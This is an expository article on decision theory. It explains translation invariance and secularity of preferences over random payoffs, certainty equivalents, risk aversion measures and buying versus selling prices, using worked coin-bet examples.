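# Translation invariance of preferences over random payoffs, and when one sum of money can stand for a risk

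## What is a preference over random payoffs?

Decision theory studies how people rank options whose results they do not yet know. When every result is a sum of money, the option is a random payoff, a sum that may be positive or negative and depends on an uncertain event. Examples include lottery tickets, shares, harvests and insurance policies, which cost their premium in most years and pay out in a bad one. A preference over random payoffs ranks them from worse to better. Economists use these rankings to explain who buys insurance and who buys shares, and specialists in mathematical finance use them to calculate how much capital should be held against a risky position. In both fields, much depends on whether the ranking is translation invariant, meaning that adding the same certain sum to two options never changes the choice between them.

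A single bet is enough to introduce the vocabulary: a fair coin pays 100 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

### States, payoffs and orders

A state is one way the uncertain matter can turn out, and each state has a probability. The coin has two states, heads and tails, each with probability 1/2. A random payoff X is a function that gives a sum of money X(s) for every state s, so the coin bet has X(heads) = 100 and X(tails) = 0. A sure sum is a random payoff that is the same in every state. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2025) treats an insurance policy as a random payoff equal to what the insurer pays in each state minus the premium.

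X ≽ Y means that a person finds X at least as good as Y, X ~ Y that the two are equally good, and X ≻ Y that X is strictly better. The relation is a preference order if it is transitive, meaning that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z. For example, someone who likes the coin bet at least as much as a sure 20, and a sure 20 at least as much as some raffle ticket, must like the coin bet at least as much as the raffle ticket.

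The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Suppose a person is willing to swap A for B and B for C, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she makes both swaps and then pays a little to exchange C for A. She now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. Some philosophers still doubt the axiom. Larry Temkin argues that a buyer might compare one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and so rank them in a circle. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. Temkin's kind of case is less likely to arise when payoffs differ only in amounts of money.

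An order is complete if the person can compare any two payoffs, so that X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X always holds. Some useful orders are incomplete. One version of the mean-variance order, which goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz, puts X above Y only when X has at least as high an expected value and no more variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value. The coin bet has expected value 50 and variance 2,500, while a sure 40 has expected value 40 and variance 0. This order doesn't rank them, because the bet has a higher expected value but also more variance.

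Two different conditions formalize the idea that more money is better. An order is monotone if adding a sure amount of money to a payoff always makes it strictly better, so the coin bet plus 1 beats the coin bet. An order is statewise monotone if a payoff that is never lower in any state is at least as good. For example, a coin bet that pays 100 or 0 must be at least as good as a sure 0. The mean-variance order meets the first condition but not the second. It is monotone because adding 1 to a payoff raises its expected value without changing its variance. It is not statewise monotone because the coin bet has more variance than a sure 0, so the order does not rank the bet as at least as good, even though the bet cannot lose money.

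An order is law invariant if only the probabilities of the payoffs matter and not the states in which they occur. A ticket that pays 100 on heads is then exactly as good as a ticket that pays 100 on tails. The two tickets may still not be interchangeable for someone whose other income depends on the same coin. Maccheroni and colleagues give the example of a wine grower whose revenue is 0 after excessive rain and 1 in any other weather. If excessive rain and drought are equally likely, insurance that pays 1 after excessive rain has the same distribution as insurance that pays 1 in a drought. With the rain policy, the grower's total is 1 in all weather, while with the drought policy it is 0 after excessive rain, 2 in a drought and 1 otherwise. These totals have different distributions, so a law invariant order may rank one above the other.

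Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. If the coin bet is at least as good as 24.9, 24.99, 24.999 and so on, it is also at least as good as 25. Levin (2006), in *Choice under Uncertainty*, states the condition in terms of mixtures: when one option is best, another worst and a third in between, some chance mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the third. In his example, the best option is 10 dollars, the middle one is nothing and the worst is being killed. Continuity then implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for 10 dollars. People take such a risk when they cross a road to save a few dollars.

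Law invariance also lets us compare payoffs that cannot be ranked state by state. Let X be the coin bet and let Y pay 0 on heads and 101 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Chance of at least 0 | Chance of at least 100 | Chance of at least 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 101 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

X is better on heads and Y is better on tails, so statewise monotonicity alone does not rank them. But for every sum of money, Y is at least as likely as X to pay that much or more. Economists then say that Y first-order stochastically dominates X. A person whose order is both law invariant and statewise monotone must rank Y at least as high as X. Because the coin is fair, law invariance makes Y exactly as good as a ticket paying 101 on heads and 0 on tails, and that ticket pays at least as much as X in every state. Levin describes dominance as a chain of improvements.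 For example, a lottery that pays $1 or $3 with equal chance can be improved by tossing another coin whenever it pays $3, and adding a dollar if that coin lands heads. The new lottery dominates the old one, and every case of first-order dominance arises from upward shifts like this. One lottery dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that never falls as money rises.

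### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

If a person can rank every pair in a finite set of options, and does so transitively, numbers can represent the ranking, with better options getting higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so their averages are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two gambles, each with two equally likely prizes. The prizes are numbered 2 and 4 in the first gamble and 0 and 5 in the second, so the averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the top prize from 5 to 10 preserves the order of the prizes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

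Expected utility theory assigns prizes numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. It assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity and, most centrally, independence. Independence means that if X is at least as good as Y, then a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. A person who prefers a sure 30 to the coin bet must also prefer a one-in-two chance of 30 to a one-in-two chance of playing the coin bet, with nothing otherwise in both cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an order over lotteries with finitely many possible prizes satisfies these assumptions exactly when some utility function u ranks the lotteries by the expected value of u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so a + bu, with b > 0, describes the same preferences as u.

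For a person with utility function u(x) = √x and no other wealth, the coin bet has expected utility ½·√0 + ½·√100 = 5. A sure 25 also has utility √25 = 5, so the person finds the two equally good. That sum is the bet's certainty equivalent, written C(X). For any increasing and continuous utility function, the certainty equivalent is the sure sum whose utility equals the bet's expected utility. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here 50 − 25 = 25. It is what the person would give up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty.

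*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of a Latin paper of 1738, quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer tries to explain why nobody would pay much for a game whose expected value is infinite. In the game, a coin is thrown until it lands heads, and the prize is 1 ducat if that happens on the first throw, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. If satisfaction grows with the square root of money, so that 40 million ducats give only twice as much satisfaction as 10 million, the game is worth a little under 3 ducats. Bernoulli preferred a logarithm, because he assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns.

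### Risk aversion and wealth

A person is risk averse if, for every random payoff, they like receiving its expected value for sure at least as much as the payoff itself. For the coin, that means they like a sure 50 at least as much as the bet. This definition doesn't use a utility function. Under expected utility, a person is risk averse exactly when u is concave, that is, when each further unit of money adds no more utility than the one before. A person with a straight-line u is risk neutral and values the bet at 50.

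How risk averse is a given person? The second derivative u'' measures how sharply the utility curve bends, but its size alone means nothing, since doubling u doubles u'' and leaves every choice as it was. Dividing by the slope u' removes the problem. The result, A(x) = −u''(x)/u'(x), is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, after the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statistician John Pratt. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of an article of 1964, ties the coefficient to the risk premium. Suppose a person owns x and faces a small risk z with expected value 0 and variance σ². The premium π solves u(x − π) = E[u(x + z)], where E stands for the expected value. To a close approximation the left side is u(x) − π·u'(x) and the right side is u(x) + ½σ²·u''(x). Setting them equal gives

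π ≈ ½ · σ² · A(x).

The premium for a small risk is approximately half the variance times the coefficient. For larger risks the approximation can be poor. For example, square-root utility has A(x) = 1/(2x), and for someone who owns nothing else, the coin bet is a sure 50 plus an even chance of winning or losing 50. The formula gives a premium of 12.5, but the true premium is 25.

If the same person has 576 in savings, the bet leaves her with 576 or 676, whose square roots are 24 and 26. The average is 25, which is the square root of 625, so the bet is as good as a sure gain of 49. Her risk premium has dropped from 25 to 1, and this time the approximation is nearly exact, at 0.998. The premium is smaller because her greater savings put her on a part of the same utility function that is almost straight.

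Economists describe this behaviour by how A(x) changes as wealth rises. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* treats one person at two levels of wealth as two people and compares their coefficients.

- Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, A(x) falls with wealth, and the premium for a given risk falls too. Square-root utility is an example.
- Under constant absolute risk aversion, A(x) is the same everywhere, and the premium for a given risk does not depend on wealth. Exponential utility has this property.
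- Under increasing absolute risk aversion, A(x) rises with wealth, so the rich pay more than the poor to avoid the same risk. Quadratic utility behaves this way, and according to the History of Economic Thought Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, John Hicks and Arrow both attacked it for that reason.

All three cases concern fixed sums of money, but many real risks grow with a person's wealth, as when an investor puts a tenth of her savings into stocks. The useful measure for these risks is relative risk aversion, R(x) = x·A(x), which describes attitudes to gambles over fractions of wealth. With square-root utility, R(x) is 1/2 at every level of wealth. Consider a gamble, adapted from one in Levin, that leaves a person with either nine tenths of her wealth or twice her wealth, at even odds. Someone with square-root utility finds it as good as a sure gain of about 40 per cent, whether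 she owns a thousand or a million. So a person can become more willing to take a fixed bet of 100 as she grows richer, while her attitude to staking a tenth of her wealth stays the same. Arrow conjectured in 1965 that people should show decreasing absolute and increasing relative risk aversion. A richer investor would then put more money into risky assets, but a smaller share of her wealth.

Before Bernoulli, mathematicians valued a gamble at its expected value and considered the circumstances of the person facing it irrelevant. Bernoulli objected with the example of a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. He thought a very poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Scaled down to the coin bet, that price is 45. The penniless person with square-root utility values the bet at 25, so she gains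 by selling it, and the owner of 576 gains by buying it. If they both had the same constant absolute risk aversion, the bet's value would not depend on what else they owned, so they would have no reason to trade.

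## What do secular and translation invariant mean?

People with the same constant absolute risk aversion put the same price on a bet because their preferences are secular and translation invariant. Roughly, a preference order is secular if every risk has a price, and translation invariance keeps that price the same whatever else the person owns. An order can have either property without the other.

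### Every risk has its price

Maccheroni and colleagues call an order secular if, for any random payoffs f and g, there is a sure sum ρ such that g ~ f − ρ. This means that taking ρ away from f makes it exactly as good as g. If ρ is negative, the person must receive money along with f to accept it in place of g. They use the slogan "every risk has its price" for this idea, citing the economist Christian Gollier. This sense of secular is unrelated to the slow, long-term trends that economists also call secular.

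If the order is monotone, only one deduction makes f exactly as good as g, because a smaller one would leave f strictly better and a larger one would leave it strictly worse. This sum is the compensation ρ(g,f), the most the person would pay to exchange g for f.

For the woman with square-root utility and 576 in savings, let g be the coin bet and f a half-insured version that pays 75 on heads and 25 on tails. Her compensation for this pair is 0.75. With f, after paying 0.75, she ends up with 650.25 or 600.25. The square roots of these amounts are 25.5 and 24.5, which average 25, her expected utility from the coin bet. She would pay 1 to exchange the coin bet for a sure 50, so removing half the spread is worth three quarters as much to her as removing all of it.

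Economists use compensations of this kind to compare how risk averse two people are. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argues that the Arrow–Pratt measures are generally too weak for comparing risky situations and give ambiguous results in standard problems of insurance and finance. In the stronger comparison he proposes, as Maccheroni and colleagues state it, Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann if he would pay at least as much as she would for every exchange of a payoff for a less risky one. A payoff f is less risky than g if the expected utility of f is at least as high as that of g for every concave utility function. Menahem Yaari's older and weaker comparison uses only what Ann and Bob would pay to remove a risk completely. In the example, Yaari's comparison uses the payment of 1 for a sure 50, while Ross's also uses the payment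 of 0.75 for half insurance.

Ross worked with expected utility and assumed, without saying so, that these payments exist. Maccheroni and colleagues made this assumption an explicit condition, which let them extend his comparison to preferences that do not follow expected utility.

They also read ρ(g,f) as a measure of how strongly a person prefers f to g. Its sign is right, since f is at least as good as g exactly when ρ(g,f) is zero or more. But its size can depend on which payoff the money comes out of. The woman with 576 in savings would give up the coin bet for 49 but pay only 48.91 to acquire it, so her preference for the bet over nothing has two slightly different strengths. They differ because paying for the bet makes her a little poorer when she faces the risk, and with square-root utility that makes her a little more risk averse.

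### When a payoff has a certainty equivalent but the order is not secular

An order is weakly secular, or solvable, if every random payoff has a certainty equivalent, which is a sure sum of money ranked equal to it. Every secular order meets this weaker condition, because f can be a payoff of zero.

A weakly secular order need not be secular. For example, a man who hates losing money might value any payoff that can lose money at its worst outcome and every other payoff at its expected value. Every payoff then has a certainty equivalent, and the coin bet's is 50. If he has to pay even 1 for the bet, he might lose that 1, so its value drops to −1. If he receives money along with the bet, its value rises above 50. No deduction or addition makes the bet exactly as good as a sure 25, so his order is weakly secular but not secular.

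His valuation has a sudden jump, unlike most preferences that economists study. An order that is complete, continuous, monotone and statewise monotone is always secular on bounded payoffs, those whose gains and losses stay within some limit. Adding a large enough bonus to f makes it better than the best outcome of g, and deducting a large enough sum makes it worse than the worst outcome of g. Since the order has no jumps, some sum in between makes the two equally good.

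If one of these conditions fails, a payoff may have no certainty equivalent. Alcantud and Bosi (2003), in *On the Existence of Certainty Equivalents of Various Relevant Types*, construct an example in which each payoff consists of λ units of some risk plus a sure sum μ, with both numbers nonnegative. The person scores each payoff as λ + 1 − exp(−μ). More sure money always raises the score, but sure money alone always scores below 1. If the risk is the coin bet, two units of it score 2, so the person prefers them to a sure million, even though they pay at most 200. The preference order is complete and continuous, but with this bounded bet it is not statewise monotone.

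Incomplete orders pose a different difficulty. Suppose a person with no other money cannot decide whether her utility function is a straight line or a square root, and ranks two options only when both functions agree. The coin bet is worth 50 under the straight line and 25 under the square root. She finds any sure sum below 25 worse than the bet and any sum above 50 better, but she cannot rank the sums in between against the bet. According to *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019), earlier work usually picked one convenient candidate, such as the lowest of these values. The paper instead defines the certainty equivalent as a set.

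Other theories assume weak secularity. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) studies risks in several goods at once, such as a harvest of uncertain amounts of wheat and olives. It assumes that each such risk is exactly as good as one particular amount of a chosen yardstick, such as wheat.

### Adding the same sum to both options

An order is translation invariant if X ≽ Y holds exactly when X + m ≽ Y + m, for all random payoffs X and Y and every sure sum m, positive or negative.

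The square-root order does not have this property. Someone with no other money values the coin bet at 25, so she prefers a sure 40. Adding 576 to both options gives her a choice between a sure 616 and a coin bet that pays 676 or 576. She values this bet at 625, so she now prefers the bet. Someone with exponential utility and a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 values the original coin bet at 38, and he chooses the sure amount in both cases.

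Checking ties, or pairs of equally good payoffs, can be enough to tell whether an order is translation invariant. Alcantud and Bosi consider complete orders over nonnegative payoffs in which every payoff has a single certainty equivalent. They prove that adding an amount to a payoff always raises its certainty equivalent by exactly that amount if and only if equally good payoffs stay equally good when the same amount is added to both.

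### Neither property implies the other

The table compares five ways of ranking payoffs. The payoffs are bounded in each case.

| Rule for ranking payoffs | Does every payoff have a certainty equivalent? | Secular? | Translation invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expected value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Markowitz: expected value no lower and variance no higher | No | No | Yes |
| Higher expected value, with lower variance as a tie-breaker | No | No | Yes |
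| Expected utility with u(x) = x − exp(−x) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst outcome if the payoff can lose money, otherwise expected value | Yes | No | No |

Under the expected-value rule, the compensation ρ(g,f) is the expected value of f minus that of g. Adding m to both payoffs does not change this difference.

Markowitz's order is translation invariant because adding m to two payoffs raises both expected values by m and doesn't change either variance. But two payoffs are equally good in this order only if they have the same expected value and the same variance. No sure sum is exactly as good as the coin bet, because the bet has some variance and a sure sum has none.

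Markowitz's order is incomplete, but a payoff can lack a certainty equivalent even under a complete order. Consider a person who always chooses the higher expected value and looks at variance only to break ties. She can compare any two payoffs, and her order is translation invariant. She prefers a sure 50 to the coin bet because it has the same expected value and less variance, but she prefers the bet to any smaller sure sum, even 49.99. The bet therefore has no certainty equivalent. Her order is not continuous, since lowering the sure sum from 50 by any amount turns a strict preference for it into a strict preference for the bet.

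Expected utility with u(x) = x − exp(−x), where x is in hundreds, gives an order that is secular but not translation invariant. It is secular because u rises continuously from minus infinity to plus infinity. As the deduction from a bounded payoff f grows, the expected utility of f therefore falls through every possible level, including that of g. The order is not translation invariant because absolute risk aversion is 1/(1 + exp(x)), which shrinks as money increases. With no other money, the coin bet is worth 45.2. With 500 added to every outcome, it is worth 49.9 more than the 500 alone. A person with this utility function prefers a sure 48 to the bet, but she prefers the bet when both options include the extra 500.

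Whether an order is secular depends on which payoffs it has to rank, so the restriction to bounded payoffs matters here. Maccheroni and colleagues also allow some payoffs with no limit on gains or losses, provided that the average of every power of the payoff is finite. A loss with a log-normal distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few very large values, meets that requirement. But its expected utility under x − exp(−x) is minus infinity, so the person finds it worse than any sure loss and it has no certainty equivalent.

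### Money already owned, or a change in the offer

The sum m can represent either money the person already owns or a change in the payoffs on offer. The difference does not matter to someone who cares only about final wealth. Owning 576 and choosing between the coin bet and a sure 40 leads to the same final totals as owning nothing and choosing between a coin toss that pays 676 or 576 and a sure 616.

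The two readings give different answers for someone who counts gains and losses from what she has now. Her choices do not depend on her wealth, but they can change when the same amount is subtracted from every option. Suppose she takes gains at face value, counts losses double, and averages the results. She prefers the coin bet, which scores 50, to a sure 45. Subtracting 50 from both options turns the bet into an even chance of winning or losing 50, which scores ½ × 50 − ½ × 100 = −25. The sure 45 becomes a sure loss of 5, which scores −10, so she takes the sure loss. If she instead had 50 less in the bank, and had got used to it, she would still prefer the original bet to the original 45.

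The opposite is also possible: an investor's choices can depend on his wealth but not on a sum added to every payoff on offer. Suppose an investor uses exponential utility for the payoffs on offer and sets his absolute risk aversion to 1 divided by his savings. He values the coin bet at 38 when he has savings of 100, and at 48.75 when he has savings of 1,000. At either level of savings, adding the same sum to every payoff on offer never changes his choice.

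Comparing the choices of rich and poor people tests the wealth reading, while experiments that turn gains into losses by subtracting the same sum from every option test the other reading.

### Wealth changes how risk averse a person is, not whether

Translation invariance is a strong requirement, but Maccheroni and colleagues prove that even without it, a person who is risk averse at one level of initial wealth is risk averse at every level. For each level of initial wealth w₀, they define her preferences as an order over changes in wealth, in which f is at least as good as g if w₀ + f ≽ w₀ + g.

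To prove this, suppose a person who owns nothing likes the expected value of every payoff at least as much as the payoff itself. If she owned 576 and faced the coin bet, her final wealth would be 676 or 576. That is also a random payoff, with expected value 626, so she likes a sure 626 at least as much. This means that when she owns 576, she likes a sure gain of 50 at least as much as the bet. The argument also works in reverse because payoffs can be negative. Facing the coin bet with no savings gives the same final wealth as owning 576 and facing a loss of 476 or 576.

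The same result has a practical meaning in insurance. Maccheroni and colleagues show that, for law invariant orders, risk aversion amounts to preferring full insurance to any other contract with the same price and distribution of payments. A policy that pays the full value of a stolen car removes the owner's uncertainty about the car whether she has 1,000 or a million in the bank, so her wealth doesn't change which policies give full cover.

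But the amount she would pay for that cover can change with her wealth. With square-root utility, for example, her risk premium falls as she gets richer. Translation invariance would also rule out this change.

The result is narrower than it may sound, because the definition of risk aversion covers payoffs of every size. Consider someone who dislikes risks that keep her wealth below some level and enjoys risks that keep it above that level. Under this definition, she is not risk averse at any wealth, since some payoffs always take her into the range where she enjoys risk. For small bets alone, she could be risk averse when poor and risk loving when rich, which is consistent with the theorem.

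### Multiplying instead of adding

An order is scale invariant, or homothetic, if multiplying both options by the same positive number never changes their ranking. For example, a person with such preferences who chooses a bet over receiving nothing would still choose it if every payoff were ten times as large.

With no other money, a person with square-root utility values the coin bet at 25 and a bet that pays 1,000 or 0 at 250. Her valuation is proportional to the payoffs, but it is not translation invariant. The person with exponential utility and absolute risk aversion of 0.01 values the first bet at 38 and the larger one at only 69. Adding a sure sum to either bet raises his valuation by exactly that sum, but his valuation is not proportional to the payoffs.

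*Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) reports that, within expected utility, the certainty equivalent scales with the payoff only for logarithmic and power utility functions. Linear utility is one of these power functions. It values payoffs at their expected value, which is both scale invariant and translation invariant. Some rules outside expected utility also have both properties, such as valuing every payoff at its worst outcome.

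Scale invariance also helps guarantee that certainty equivalents exist. Alcantud and Bosi study complete orders over nonnegative payoffs in which no payoff is worse than zero. If such an order is continuous and scale invariant, and a sure 1 is strictly better than 0, then every payoff has a certainty equivalent. Their earlier example, in which two coin bets are preferred to any sure sum, is continuous but not scale invariant.

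### One property with many names

Different fields discovered translation invariance separately and named it after what mattered to them. The mathematician Johann Pfanzagl called it consistency in 1959. Decision analysts, who help organisations make difficult choices, call it the delta property, which means that if every prize of a lottery goes up by Δ, so does its certainty equivalent. An analyst can then price a project without asking how much money the client has. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) uses the name wealth invariance, which suggests reading m as money already owned.

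In mathematical finance, "translation invariance" usually describes a numerical measure of risk rather than a ranking. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, calls a measure of risk cash-additive if adding a sure sum s to a position lowers its risk by exactly s. He also lists other names for this property. Work on insurance premiums used "translation invariance" before Philippe Artzner and colleagues did so in the paper that made the property popular in finance. Other authors prefer "translation equivariance" or "additivity". Yaari had earlier interpreted the property in economic terms as linearity in payments.

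"Equivariance" is the more accurate word for a numerical measure, because its value changes when a sure sum is added to the payoffs, while the ranking stays the same. Variance, for example, doesn't change when a sure sum is added, so a mathematician could reasonably call it translation invariant, but Hamel points out that it is not cash-additive. Ranking payoffs by lower variance gives a translation invariant order, but the order is not monotone, and it is useless for most purposes because it treats a sure 1 and a sure million as equally good.

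The word "monotonicity" can also mislead. Alcantud and Bosi note that authors often use it for the translation invariance of certainty equivalents. More commonly, it means that more money is better. The variance order shows that these two conditions are different.

A similar property is risk invariance. An order is risk invariant if adding the same independent risk, with an expected value of zero, to both options never changes the choice between them. *Monotone additive statistics* proves that wealth invariance and risk invariance are equivalent for expected utility preferences in which more money is never worse. Without that condition, an order can be risk invariant but not wealth invariant. For example, suppose a person ranks payoffs by the expected value of their square. An independent risk with expected value zero adds its own variance to the score of every payoff, so the ranking stays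 the same. Adding a sure amount to every payoff, however, can reverse the ranking. The person prefers a loss of 2, which scores 4, to a gain of 1, which scores 1. Adding 3 to both turns the loss into a gain of 1 and the gain into a gain of 4, with scores of 1 and 16, so the person's preference switches.

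## Why does a risk then reduce to a single monetary number?

Under a monotone, secular order, every payoff has a certainty equivalent in money, and the better of two payoffs has the higher one, even if the order is not translation invariant. But only translation invariance guarantees that certainty equivalents don't change with wealth and that they show what a person would pay to exchange one risk for another.

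### Ranking payoffs by their certainty equivalents

In a monotone, secular order, every payoff g has exactly one certainty equivalent, C(g) = −ρ(g,0). Maccheroni and colleagues prove that certainty equivalents rank payoffs correctly.

Since f ~ C(f) and g ~ C(g), transitivity implies that f ≽ g exactly when C(f) ≽ C(g). Both C(f) and C(g) are sure sums, and more sure money is strictly better, so f ≽ g exactly when C(f) ≥ C(g). Every monotone, secular order is therefore complete, because any two numbers can be compared.

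Certainty equivalents can still be a poor guide to compensations. Suppose a woman owns 100 and has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. The coin bet leaves her with 200 or 100. Averaging logarithms is equivalent to taking a geometric mean, so the bet is as good to her as a certain final wealth of √(200 × 100) = 141.42, and its certainty equivalent is 41.42. The half-insured version, which pays 75 on heads and 25 on tails, has a certainty equivalent of 47.90.

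The difference is 6.48, but she would pay only 6.39 to exchange the coin bet for the half-insured one. The payment r solves (175 − r)(125 − r) = 200 × 100. As in the earlier example with square-root utility, paying makes her slightly more risk averse.

### From pairs of payoffs to single payoffs

For a monotone, secular order, the following statements are equivalent:

- The order is translation invariant.
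- C(X + m) = C(X) + m for every payoff X and every sure sum m.
- ρ(g,f) = C(f) − C(g) for every pair of payoffs f and g.

If the order is translation invariant, adding m to both sides of X ~ C(X) gives X + m ~ C(X) + m. Since C(X) + m is a sure sum, it is the certainty equivalent of X + m.

Conversely, suppose that adding m to a payoff always raises its certainty equivalent by m. The preference X ≽ Y means that C(X) ≥ C(Y), which holds exactly when C(X) + m ≥ C(Y) + m. By assumption, the second inequality is the same as C(X + m) ≥ C(Y + m), so X ≽ Y exactly when X + m ≽ Y + m. Alcantud and Bosi use much the same argument for nonnegative payoffs.

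The compensation ρ(g,f) is defined by g ~ f − ρ(g,f). Equally good payoffs have the same certainty equivalent, so C(g) = C(f − ρ(g,f)). If adding a sure amount to a payoff, or subtracting one, changes C by exactly that amount, the right-hand side equals C(f) − ρ(g,f), so ρ(g,f) = C(f) − C(g).

For the converse, let g be X and f be X + m. A person would pay exactly m to exchange X for X + m, because after paying she has X again. If compensations are differences between certainty equivalents, then m = C(X + m) − C(X).

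The expected-value rule is a special case, in which each certainty equivalent is an expected value.

The formula also implies that, for translation-invariant orders, being weakly secular is equivalent to being secular. If every payoff has a certainty equivalent, then deducting C(f) − C(g) from f leaves a payoff as good as a sure C(g), and therefore as good as g.

A man with exponential utility and a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 values the coin bet at 37.99, the half-insured bet at 46.91 and a sure 50 at 50. He would pay 8.92 to go from no insurance to half insurance and 3.09 to go from half to full, which add up to the 12.01 he would pay to go straight from none to full. The woman with logarithmic utility and 100 in savings would pay about 6.4 for the first step and 2.1 for the second, a total of 8.5, but she would pay 8.6 to go straight to full insurance.

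An insurer needs only ten numbers to predict what the man would pay for any exchange among ten policies, but for the woman it might need a separate number for each of the 90 ordered pairs.

### Selling prices and buying prices

A person who owns a bet has a selling price, the smallest sure sum she would accept for it. If she does not own the bet, she has a buying price, the largest sum she would pay for it. Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, defines both prices at a given level of wealth. For someone who cares about final wealth and owns w, the selling price s and the buying price b satisfy

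w + X ~ w + s and w + X − b ~ w.

The selling price of X is its certainty equivalent for someone who owns w. The capital requirement is the smallest sure sum that makes X acceptable, and the buying price is minus that sum. If the requirement is negative, the person could give up some money and still accept X.

The table gives these numbers for the coin bet.

| | Logarithmic utility, wealth 100 | Logarithmic utility, wealth 1,000 | Exponential utility, any wealth |
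|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price (certainty equivalent) | 41.42 | 48.81 | 37.99 |
| Buying price | 38.20 | 48.75 | 37.99 |
| Capital requirement | −38.20 | −48.75 | −37.99 |

At a wealth of 100, the woman's buying price solves (200 − b)(100 − b) = 100². For the man, wealth multiplies both sides of each equation by the same factor and cancels out, so both of his prices are −100 × ln(½e⁻¹ + ½) = 37.99.

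The selling price s and the buying price b of a risk X are equal under every monotone, secular order that is translation invariant, including orders that do not follow expected utility. The selling price satisfies w + X ~ w + s, where w is the person's wealth, and subtracting w from both sides gives X ~ s. The buying price satisfies w + X − b ~ w, and subtracting w − b from both sides gives X ~ b. Both prices therefore equal the certainty equivalent C(X), whatever the person owns.

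The converse is also true. If someone's buying and selling prices agree for every payoff at even one level of wealth, then the order is translation invariant. This is because, as Lewandowski shows, the buying price under expected utility always moves one for one with sure money, so a selling price that matches it must do the same. The woman's selling price does not. If the coin bet comes with an extra 900, she will pay exactly 900 more for the bundle, but when she has 100 of her own, she asks 948.81 for it, which is 907.39 more than she asks for the bet alone.

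For a risk-averse person who follows expected utility, Lewandowski proves that the two prices are equal and independent of wealth exactly when absolute risk aversion is constant. The result goes back to Pratt and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. If absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, both prices rise with wealth, and a positive buying price is always below the selling price. Lewandowski (2014), in *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory*, concludes that under expected utility only wealth effects can cause a gap between the prices. With logarithmic or power utility, both prices approach the expected value as wealth grows. The woman's gap shrinks from 3.22 at a wealth of 100 to 0.06 at 1,000, while the gaps in experiments are usually much larger.

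A trader cannot profit from the woman's two prices by buying the bet from her and selling it back. If she pays 38.20 for the bet, she has 61.80 left, and at that wealth her selling price is also 38.20. If she starts with the bet and 100 in savings and sells the bet for 41.42, she has 141.42 and would pay up to 41.42 to buy it back.

However, her buying and selling prices can rank bets differently. Suppose a long shot pays 310 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. At a wealth of 100, she would sell the long shot for 42.30 and the coin bet for 41.42, but she would pay 35.60 for the long shot and 38.20 for the coin bet. Lewandowski calls this pattern a buying/selling price reversal. It happens because paying for a bet makes her poorer, and therefore more averse to the riskier bet. The man with exponential utility values the long shot at 27.28 whether he is buying or selling, so he always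 ranks it below the coin bet.

### The same curve at every level

We can draw a payoff that depends on one coin toss as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the payoff on heads, and the vertical axis shows the payoff on tails. The coin bet is the point (100, 0). Sure sums lie on the diagonal, where the two payoffs are equal. Adding a sure sum m to a payoff moves its point right by m and up by m, parallel to the diagonal.

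An indifference curve connects payoffs that are equally good. If the order is translation invariant, adding m to every payoff on a curve leaves them equally good to each other, so the shifted payoffs form another indifference curve. All the curves are therefore copies of one curve, shifted along the diagonal. For the man with exponential utility, the curve through the origin consists of the points (x, y) with exp(−x/100) + exp(−y/100) = 2. Adding 37.99 to both coordinates of each point gives the curve through the coin bet.

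When the woman owns 100, her curve through the origin is (100 + x)(100 + y) = 10,000, and her curve through the coin bet is (100 + x)(100 + y) = 20,000. From the origin, we must add 41.42 to both payoffs to reach the higher curve, and this is her selling price. From the coin bet, we must subtract 38.20 from both payoffs to reach the lower curve, and this is her buying price. The prices differ because her curves are not copies of each other, so the gap between them, measured by changing both payoffs by the same amount, depends on where we start. Measured this way, the man's curves are the same distance apart everywhere.

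The graph also shows that the risk premium depends only on a payoff's deviations from its expected value. Every payoff X is the sum of its expected value, which is a sure amount, and these deviations, so translation invariance implies C(X) = E[X] + C(X − E[X]). The man has a risk premium of 12.01 for the coin bet, for a bet that pays 1,100 or 1,000, and for an even chance of winning or losing 50, because all three have the same deviations. *Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion* studies preferences with this structure, measuring outcomes in utility. There, an option's value is its mean utility minus a penalty that depends only on the deviations from the mean.

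### Recovering the order from the acceptance set

A person's acceptance set contains every payoff that is at least as good as receiving nothing. On the graph, it consists of the indifference curve through the origin and everything above it. Since the other curves are copies of this one, the acceptance set determines the whole order.

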